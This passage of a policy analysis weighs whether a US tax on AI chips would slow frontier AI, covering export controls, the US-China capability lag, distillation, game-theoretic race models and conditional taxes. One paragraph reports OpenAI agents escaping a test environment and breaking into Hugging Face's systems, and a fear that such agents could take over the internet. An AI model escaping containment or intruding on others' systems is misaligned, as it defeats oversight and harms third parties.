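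It is also unclear how much of China's effort is a response to the controls. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022. When it refused to let companies import the H20, McGuire called this almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get a better chip from Washington. Washington then offered one with six times the processing power, and Beijing restricted that too. In *Game-changer?*, Feng (2026) reports that analysts think China wanted temporary relief from a shortage of training chips but remained committed to self-sufficiency. If so, Beijing will reserve much of the market for Huawei whatever Washington does. This weakens Huang's argument, because Nvidia cannot keep a market that China has decided to close. It also makes McGuire's three million H200s look unlikely.

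The evidence suggests that the controls have made China more determined to make its own chips but have reduced how many it produces, and that they will probably keep doing so until at least 2028. How long the reduction lasts depends on CXMT. SemiAnalysis, in figures that Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to process 100,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028, twenty times as many as at the end of 2025.

A US tax on chip imports would not add to China's incentive to make its own chips the way an export ban does. A ban creates customers for Huawei by making American chips scarce in China, whereas a tax would make Nvidia's chips cheaper outside the US and so take customers from Huawei wherever the two companies compete. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar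 as the Ascend and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. If the tax lowered the B300's price abroad to $35,000, it would provide nearly four times as much arithmetic per dollar and about 14 per cent more bandwidth, which would give an undecided buyer in the Gulf more reason to choose Nvidia.

The lower price would matter little in China as long as import limits keep buyers there from getting as many foreign chips as they want. A tax that Chinese buyers also had to pay, such as one on manufacture or exports, would instead raise the price of those chips and make Huawei's more attractive.

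An import tax could indirectly help Huawei get memory. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung, after failing to sell its HBM for use in Western AI chips, sold it to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of the 2024 controls and their enforcement. If an American tax reduced Nvidia's orders, Korean memory makers could again have spare stacks and an eager buyer in China.

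The amounts would probably be modest. In the example above, factories make 0.5 million fewer H100-equivalents, or about 140,000 of the chips that Nvidia now sells. At eight stacks of HBM a chip, this would free about 1.1 million stacks, enough for roughly 140,000 Ascend 910Cs if the memory fitted them. Those would be equal in compute to about 84,000 H100s, or a little over 5 per cent of what American companies had given up. Shipping this memory to China is now illegal, so Huawei would need smugglers to get it. Other chipmakers would also probably buy it first while HBM is short everywhere.

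## If the leading country slows down, do its followers slow down too?

An American chip tax can delay the frontier only while the world's best models are American. If Chinese labs maintain their previous pace, they will eventually catch up, and a tax they do not pay cannot delay what they build next. How much delay the tax can cause before then depends on the size of the American lead and on whether a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese labs, which learn a good deal from American models.

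### A model of a leader and a follower

Suppose only two countries matter, and the frontier is the best model either one has. We can measure capability in months of progress, where one month is the progress the leader made each month before the tax. The leader is 8 months ahead when a tax cuts its pace by 20 per cent, while the rival moves at the leader's old pace.

The 8-month gap closes by 0.2 months every month, so the rival draws level after 8 / 0.2 = 40 months. By then the leader has made 32 months of progress instead of 40, so the frontier is 8 months behind where it would have been without the tax. After that the rival moves the frontier forward at the old pace, so the delay stays at 8 months. A tax that cut the leader's pace by 40 per cent would bring the rival level in 20 months, but the delay would still be 8 months, the length of the original lead.

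Now suppose the rival depends on the leader, and a share m of any slowdown in the leader passes to it. If the tax cuts the leader's pace by c, the rival's pace falls by m × c, so the gap closes by (1 − m) × c each month. The rival needs lead / ((1 − m) × c) months to catch up, and the frontier loses c months of progress in each of them. The c cancels out:

total delay = lead / (1 − m)

With a 20 per cent cut in the leader's pace, the results are:

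| Share passed on (m) | 8-month lead: rival draws level after | Total delay | 3-month lead: rival draws level after | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 months | 8 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 80 months | 16 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 160 months | 32 months | 60 months | 12 months |
| 1 | never | no limit | never | no limit |

The formula assumes that the rival returns to full pace once it is ahead, but it might not if it had relied on copying the leader. At m = 0.5, the rival would then keep moving at 90 per cent of the old pace, and the frontier would be delayed by another 1.2 months every year. The formula also assumes that the tax does not speed the rival up. If displaced chips reached Chinese labs, m could be negative. At m = −0.25, the total delay would be 6.4 months.

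A 20 per cent cut in pace is also much more than a constant 25 per cent tax would achieve. In the two-region model, that tax reduced American chip purchases by 8 to 17 per cent. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, this reduction would set American labs back once, by three to seven weeks, after which they would progress at their old speed. Whatever the value of m, an 8-month lead would shrink by at most seven weeks, and the frontier would be delayed by the full three to seven weeks. To keep the leader's pace 20 per cent lower for 40 months, a government would have to keep raising the tax until the leader had 60 per cent less compute than without the tax. With a demand elasticity of 1.3, chips would by then cost buyers at least twice as much.

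The leading labs might lose less than other American buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. The frontier labs' share has been growing. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. The labs kept expanding in 2026 even as chip rental prices rose by around 30 per cent. Their own demand probably caused that rise, so it is poor evidence of how they would respond to a tax, but it suggests that they can outbid other users.

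The same chip tax would slow the leading country more in 2030 than in 2027, because its largest AI companies will have fewer other users to outbid for compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. They have two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five.

### How long is the American lead?

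The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months over that period, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Most figures for 2026 compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It would understate China's position if a Chinese company had a closed model better than the best open ones, but that does not seem to have been true in April 2026, when Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index and a preview of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2.

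Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, placed that Chinese model about 8 months behind the frontier in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute placed the same model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. NDTV reports that the institute estimated a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

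These estimates differ partly because companies release models at intervals, so a follower's score rarely matches any one of the leader's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the lag depends on whether it is measured from the frontier model just above the follower or the one just below, and prefers to fit a smooth line. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 points, between GPT-5's 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5. Moonshot released it five months after Gemini 3 Pro but more than eight months after GPT-5. A straight line between the two American models puts the lag at just under seven months.

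Raschka counts from the first American model that equalled or beat the follower, which gives the shortest of these lags. The lag also depends on the date of the comparison, and is smallest on the day the follower releases its model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because no better open-weight model had appeared.

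The choice of benchmarks makes a larger difference. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on eight with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and followers may do this more than leaders, so the eight-to-ten-month estimate is probably closer to the truth.

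The lag also varies between skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Raschka puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at release, but Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American government test of hacking ability, where the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent. A general index can hide such a weakness because it averages over many skills.

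All of these comparisons use models that the public can test. American and Chinese labs may both reach a given score months before they release the model that achieved it. If American labs hold their models back longer than Chinese labs do, their true lead is longer than any of these figures.

Most of the evidence is consistent with a lead of four to eight months, so the eight months used in the worked example is towards the long end. If the lead is only four months, the maximum delay at any value of m is half as long.

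### How much do Chinese labs rely on American ones?

Chinese labs are closer behind American ones than you would expect from their compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If compute doubles every six months, a tenfold gap amounts to 20 months of growth. If better algorithms also double what each chip can achieve every six months, and Chinese labs get them as soon as American ones do, the gap would still amount to 10 months.

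Some of the difference may come from how Chinese labs use their chips. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests that because people in China took up AI later, Chinese labs can use more of their compute for training and less for serving customers. An American slowdown would leave this advantage in place, but it might end the benefit Chinese labs get from American models.

**Distillation** is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them.

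The best public test of how much distillation helps comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own R1. R1 correctly answered 71.5 per cent of the difficult science questions in GPQA. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark. Such a large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability.

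Evidence from broader sets of benchmarks suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Since the other methods also helped, Epoch AI treats a factor of six as the upper limit on what distillation saves. It tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but does not close it. If distillation is worth a factor of three, it saves a follower between 5 and 10 months by the same conversion as above, which is as long as the follower's whole lag.

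Getting enough data does not seem difficult. A developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens of text, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But a lab that wants a model to reason well in many settings also needs reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error, and this takes additional compute.

If American labs released their next models two months late, rivals that distill those models would get this data two months late as well, so distillation passes on a slowdown fairly directly. American labs could also cut off this data by keeping their best models private or selling them only to chosen customers. That would lengthen their lead but lower m, because rivals that can no longer learn from American models are affected less when American labs slow down.

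Followers also catch up through published research and imitation, though more slowly. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Sometimes other labs may only need to know that something can be done before they put their effort into it. In those cases, a leader that made its discoveries later would delay the other labs too.

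Even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model that copied it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the American model it matched. Moonshot must have done most of the work before the American model was public, so it cannot have matched that model just by copying it, although it may have learned from earlier ones.

**Staff movement** probably carries less knowledge to China than it could. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living. Employees who leave an American lab are therefore more likely to take their knowledge to another American company than to a Chinese one.

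The leader's compute matters most to everyone else when it is used for experiments. A lab finds out whether a new algorithm works by training models with it, and some improvements show their full value only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves proportionally more compute as training runs grow, for example. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed many of the most important advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. According to Interconnects, researchers at Moonshot were shocked by a joke that the average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100s to work with. If a tax left American labs with fewer chips for experiments, the whole world might wait longer for ideas that only large experiments can test.

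But MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on training their final models. They would have little reason to do so if they could copy what American labs had already learned. This is good evidence that m is well below 1.

Chinese labs also develop new methods themselves. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it answers, and GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Chan also cites DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Z.ai has adopted, and a design from Moonshot that lets a model handle up to a million tokens at once with much less compute. Chan attributes this focus on efficiency largely to the shortage of chips. An American tax would not relieve that shortage while export controls hold, so this work should continue at about the same pace.

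American companies also borrow from China. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups build on Chinese models. Adopting finished products does little to advance the frontier, but American labs can also use the methods that Chinese labs publish. Epoch AI gives this as one reason imitation doesn't favour followers much. If American labs draw on Chinese research, a tax would slow them less than their loss of chips suggests, because they could still use that research.

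### Why m may change as the gap closes

The further ahead the leader is, the more a follower can learn from it, so the share m is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose that a rival working alone would move at 60 per cent of the leader's pre-tax pace, and that imitation adds 5 percentage points for every month the rival is behind. With a lag of 8 months, imitation adds 40 points and the rival keeps up. The tax then cuts the leader's pace to 80 per cent. The rival gains ground at first, but it learns less as it gets closer. At a lag of 4 months, imitation adds only 20 points, so both countries move at 80 per cent and the rival never catches up. For as long as the tax works, the frontier keeps falling further behind where it would have been otherwise.

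If the rival could reach 90 per cent of the old pace alone, imitation would add 1.25 points for each month of lag, and the rival would overtake after about 55 months, when the frontier would be 11 months late. In this version of the model, the rival overtakes only if its own pace is faster than the leader's reduced pace. A mild tax could therefore leave the leader in front indefinitely, but under a severe one the leader would lose its lead.

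The lag between American and Chinese labs has been fairly steady over the last few years. This could be because Chinese labs depend on American progress, or because both countries' compute has grown at similar rates. Epoch AI leans towards the second explanation. A slowdown by American labs while Chinese labs kept their chips could show which is right, but this has not happened.

The evidence puts m, which measures how much China depends on the United States, between 0 and 1 but does not narrow it much further. With a lead of 4 to 8 months and m between 0.25 and 0.75, the maximum delay to the frontier ranges from about 5 to 32 months. A constant 25 per cent tax might delay American labs by three to seven weeks, which is less than a third of even the lowest maximum. For such a tax, m affects how much of the American lead is left, but not how late the frontier is.

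### When AI speeds up AI research

In the model so far, a month of work always produces the same amount of progress. That stops being true once AI does much of the research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI for research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A lab with better models and more chips to run them on could then increase its lead over its rivals, even if the compute gap stayed the same.

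Suppose that research speed doubles with every 24 months of progress, and that one lab works 10 per cent more slowly than another because it has 10 per cent less compute. The slower lab would be 1.8 months behind after one year and about 7 months behind after two. If progress did not speed up research, those gaps would be 1.2 and 2.4 months. The doubling rate is only illustrative, and real progress would probably run into other limits, such as the time experiments take.

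Under the same assumption, a tax's effect on the leader depends on the size of its lead. A country 8 months ahead would do research 26 per cent faster than its rival (2^(8/24) ≈ 1.26), so its lead would be growing before the tax. If the tax cut its pace by 20 per cent, it would still be about 1 per cent faster and would keep its lead. The same cut would take a country only 3 months ahead from 9 per cent faster than its rival to 13 per cent slower. The rival would overtake it and then benefit from the feedback itself.

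This calculation assumes that each country can use only its own AI. If American labs sell their best research models to everyone, Chinese scientists can use them too, and the advantage of being ahead is smaller. If the labs keep those models to themselves, which they have more reason to do when the models are good at AI research, Chinese labs can't use or distil them. A tax would also slow the leader more than it does now, because the same chips would run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them.

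## Does slowing down alone mean losing the race?

Many opponents of an American chip tax care less about when the frontier arrives than about which country reaches it first. They see the United States as being in a race with China, which it would lose by slowing down alone. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. China is racing the United States to build the most powerful AI.
2. China will not slow down if the United States does.
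3. The winner gains a decisive advantage over the loser.
4. A chip tax would cost the United States more by shrinking its lead than it would gain by making AI safer.

Most people who make the argument state only part of it. ITIF argues that a compute tax would do little to slow AI worldwide and would weaken American leadership. Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if you tax AI "it goes elsewhere", and that he wants decisions about it made in America "rather than in China". President Trump went furthest when a reporter asked him on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", and that he suggested winning would itself help with the risks.

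Trump's reasoning applies to anything that slows American labs, including a tax, though he was not talking about one. His claim depends on how much the winner gets, while ITIF's could be true even if winning were worth nothing.

### Is China racing for the same thing?

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that slowing down alone would lose America the race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he writes that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, its strategy is to accept models one or two years behind America's and try to win by putting AI to work sooner in factories, robots and weapons. Alexander argues that a government that believed in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would worry more about coming second. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the companies building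 China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military.

Beijing has limited H200 imports to protect domestic chipmakers, which fits this account. A government that expected the next two years to decide the AI race would be unlikely to hold back chips for that reason.

This helps the case for a tax less than it might seem to. A company that copies quickly can overtake a slower leader even if its government never decided to race. Chinese leaders may also change their minds about racing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written in September by Anthropic's chief executive, says that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that claim could persuade them to race.

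Governments have misjudged a rival's progress before. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recall in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the United States pressed ahead with the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. American officials know more about Chinese AI than their predecessors knew about the German bomb, because anyone can download and test China's best open models.

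### What does the winner get?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

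Some people building AI share that worry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes no lab has solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Such a system would harm Americans whether an American or a Chinese lab had built it.

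This is a good reply to the idea that winning the race removes the risks. But it does not show that slowing down alone is safe, because an American tax would not make a Chinese lab more careful.

Belief in a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if it is false. The Cairo Review warns that a government might attack a rival's data centres if it thinks the rival is about to gain such an advantage, or that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips.

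The harm from losing matters as much as the chance of losing. Suppose that safe AI built first in America is worth 1 to the United States, a disaster is worth 0, and safe AI built first in China is worth 1 − e. In race models, e is known as *enmity*. Suppose also that at full speed America has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the first powerful AI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, whoever builds it. If America slows down, its chance of winning falls to 75 per cent, but the chance of safety rises to 80 per cent.

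| | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.665 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| Slowing down | 0.8 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 |

Slowing down is better as long as e is below about 0.77. Two people who agree on all these probabilities could therefore still disagree about a tax if one of them thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

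### How much of the lead would a tax use up?

Alexander compares the cost of safety rules with America's advantage in compute, which he puts at ten to one, worth a lead of one to two years. He considers laws like California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish safety policies and report dangerous capabilities. He estimates that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, at most 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a leading model. People at AI labs suggested raising this to 1 per cent to allow for staff, complexity and delay, and Alexander adds another 1 per cent for future rules. With that 2 per cent included, the United States could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's instead of ten times.

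A 25 per cent American chip tax would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese chip purchases by about 11 per cent with a binding quota on China's purchases and about 25 per cent without one. A ten-to-one advantage would therefore shrink to 8.9 to one with the quota or 7.5 to one without it. If compute doubles every six months, the United States would lose about one month of its lead with the quota and two and a half months without it.

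Alexander's conclusion therefore does not necessarily apply to a chip tax, which would slow American AI substantially if it achieved its purpose. He allows that fear of China would be a relevant objection to rules that strong, especially once China has solved its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s.

Export policy matters far more than either. Alexander cites an IFP projection that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio could fall to 1.7. By the same conversion, a drop from 10 to 1.7 would shorten the US lead by about 15 months. Beijing's import limits have so far prevented that drop. But anyone who would accept those sales cannot consistently reject a 25 per cent tax because it shortens the lead.

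The country loses a month or two but gains time to make AI safer. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used it for alignment. He thinks extra time would have been less useful in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years. If the United States leads by four to eight months, it would lose that lead by delaying alone for either length of time.

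A tax is also an inefficient way to use a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve its later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout.

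The 25 per cent tax would set American labs back by three to seven weeks, which is closer to the 14-day wait than to the longer one. But a lab that waits already has the new model and can study it during the delay, while a lab that pays the tax gets the model later and has fewer chips for safety experiments until then. The government could make up for some of this by spending the revenue on safety research.

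### What happens to safety when the gap narrows?

Three game-theoretic models describe how competitors trade safety for speed. In all three, a disaster harms everyone, so winning the race is not always good.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. As in the calculation above, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

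Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The follower can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. That gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Cutting corners pays whenever s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as s being greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore cannot afford to be safer than

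s = Δ/e

unless the gap is larger than e, in which case it can be completely safe.

Suppose e is 0.5 and each month of lead is worth 0.05 of capability, a figure chosen only for illustration. With a lead of eight months, Δ is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If the tax shortens the lead by one month, Δ falls to 0.35, safety falls to 0.7 and the chance of disaster rises to 30 per cent. If the two countries then trusted each other a little more, so that e fell from 0.5 to about 0.44, safety would return to 0.8.

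Supporters of the race argument can fairly cite this result, but the model cannot show the benefits of a slowdown because it does not include time. In the model, safety comes only from giving up speed relative to a rival, so an extra year of research would change nothing.

The gap that matters is between the first team and the second, which is usually another American lab because Chinese labs are months behind. Both would pay the same tax. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind. A national tax would slow all the American labs together. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Naudé and Dimitri of a race within one country, in which a tax on developing the technology can encourage competitors to cooperate and so reduce the risk.

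*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the missing element of time. Two states learn about a technology, moving by chance from knowledge level 1 to 2 to 3. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, the technology is safe. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e.

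The dangerous moment comes when one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. The laggard can wait and hope to catch up, or gamble on a technology it barely understands. Its choice depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that its primitive version works:

- **If the product is high,** the laggard gambles. The world is safer if it catches up, because it could then get the same performance from a version it understands better.
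- **If the product is lower,** the laggard holds back until it draws level, and then both states deploy early. The world is safer if the gap stays open.
- **If the product is very low,** both can wait until the technology is safe.

So a tax that narrowed the gap could make the race safer or more dangerous. Chinese labs are capable enough to fit the first case, the frustrated laggard, but Beijing has been patient about chips and doesn't look desperate. Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results to manage the gap between great powers. They think reducing enmity or dissuading both sides from deploying may work better.

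They also find that safety research can increase the overall risk. If it makes a risky technology only somewhat safer, rivals may deploy a version they would otherwise have held back. The extra time from a tax would be most useful if researchers used it to make the technology much safer than that.

The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues extends Armstrong's by adding luck, so the state with the higher score does not always win. Its chance of winning is

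1 / (1 + exp(−d × gap))

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and d is the *decisiveness* of the race. Take a tax that halves the gap from 0.2 to 0.1. If d is 2, the leader's chance of winning falls from 60 to 55 per cent. If d is 20, it falls from 98 to 88 per cent. The leader loses more in the decisive race, and decisive races are usually also the ones in which both sides cut safety the most. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That describes most new AI models, which is a point in favour of the race argument.

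Rival states compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, but take more risks when they learn that they are close. On balance, openness is safer than secrecy unless winning the race would bring a very decisive advantage. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

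Chinese leaders could make a similar mistake about the models that American labs keep to themselves. A chip tax would produce official figures on how many chips American companies buy, and publishing them might correct an exaggerated fear. But if the figures showed that the gap was closing, publishing them might encourage China to try harder.

### Would China slow down if the United States went first?

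In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (the text appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi). The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

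Amodei's September plan follows the same logic. Anthropic committed to take the first step alone, by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Only the first step is unilateral, and it does not slow AI development by itself.

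The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed a coordinated slowdown. Trump dismissed the idea the next day, and his adviser David Sacks defended minimal regulation that weekend (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and thought global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

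Yet the US government had already held back American companies that year. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays were about as long as the one from a 25 per cent chip tax. They affected products more than research, but they show that the government will accept a few weeks' delay when it sees a specific danger.

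*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, on the weekend of Trump's remarks, China's president, Xi Jinping, used a BRICS summit in New Delhi to propose a China-led network of open-source AI for developing economies. The proposal invites countries to use Chinese AI and contains no promise to slow down. It fits Alexander's picture of a China that competes more over who uses AI than over who has the best model. If a tax made American AI more expensive or delayed it, more countries might join the Chinese network, a risk that the race models leave out.

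Lifland nevertheless wants the United States to pause first. The AI Futures Project favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Alexander argues more modestly that the Chinese are having their own debate about whether they can afford to put safety first, and that American restraint might help those who think they can.

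One objection to slowing down alone is that a country cannot bargain with a concession it has already made. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact works only if the gap between the two is moderate. A leader that has lost its lead by slowing down has less to share.

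A chip tax would be a weak signal that the United States intends to slow AI. It would be more credible than a speech because it costs money. But every chip levy the United States has introduced or proposed since 2025 was meant to raise revenue, win factories or restrain trade rivals, and Beijing could easily assume a new one had the same aims. A pause in research or a waiting period would be much harder to misread. No country has tried any of these measures to slow AI, so any claim about whether China would respond is a guess.

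### A tax that waits for other countries

A government could avoid the choice by passing a tax that takes effect only when other countries adopt one. Suppose that a slowdown by either country makes both of them safer, which is worth 3 to each. A country that slows down alone also loses 5 to the other, because the lead shifts. The payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

| | China races on | China slows down |
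|---|---|---|
| **United States races on** | 0, 0 | 8, −2 |
| **United States slows down** | −2, 8 | 6, 6 |

If the United States taxes chips unconditionally, China's payoff is 8 if it keeps racing and 6 if it adopts a tax too, so it keeps racing and the United States ends up worse off than before. If the American tax starts only when China's does, China's payoff is 0 if it keeps racing and 6 if it adopts the tax, so it adopts the tax.

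Now suppose the shift in the lead is worth only 2. The United States then gains 1 by slowing down alone, and China gets 5 by racing on and 6 by joining. Both would slow down even if the tax were unconditional. Making the tax conditional therefore helps only when the lead is worth more to a country than the safety it gets from its own restraint. This is the fourth premise of the race argument. If it is false, the condition delays a tax that the country should have adopted anyway.

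The conditional tax also fails if Chinese leaders see little danger in AI, because they would gain nothing from a slowdown and have no reason to join. If Alexander is right that Beijing is sceptical about superintelligence, China is a less worrying rival, but it is also less likely to agree to the tax.

Equal tax rates would not slow the two countries equally. The number of chips China gets depends more on shortages and import limits than on price, so a 25 per cent Chinese tax would mostly take money from importers and leave the number of chips unchanged. Beijing could also return the revenue to its AI companies as subsidies. The condition would therefore have to be based on compute instead of tax rates, and each country would need a way to count the other's chips. According to Hsiao, Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be unachievable.

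Tying the tax rate to what allies do would be easier. Congress could set a rate of 10 per cent immediately and raise it to 25 per cent once, say, Canada, Britain and the European Union adopted the same tax. American companies would then have fewer untaxed places to build, and officials in these countries could check each other's customs and company records. This plan resembles the second step of Amodei's. But it would not slow China, so the United States would still risk part of its lead.

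The law could limit that risk by suspending the tax if the American lead fell below a fixed number of months. But estimates of the lead vary so much by method that, if the threshold were five months, the choice of method could determine whether the tax was suspended. Companies would lobby for whichever method gave the shortest lead. Congress would have to choose the tests in advance and assign them to an agency that the companies could not easily influence.

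## Could Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands tax chips for every buyer?

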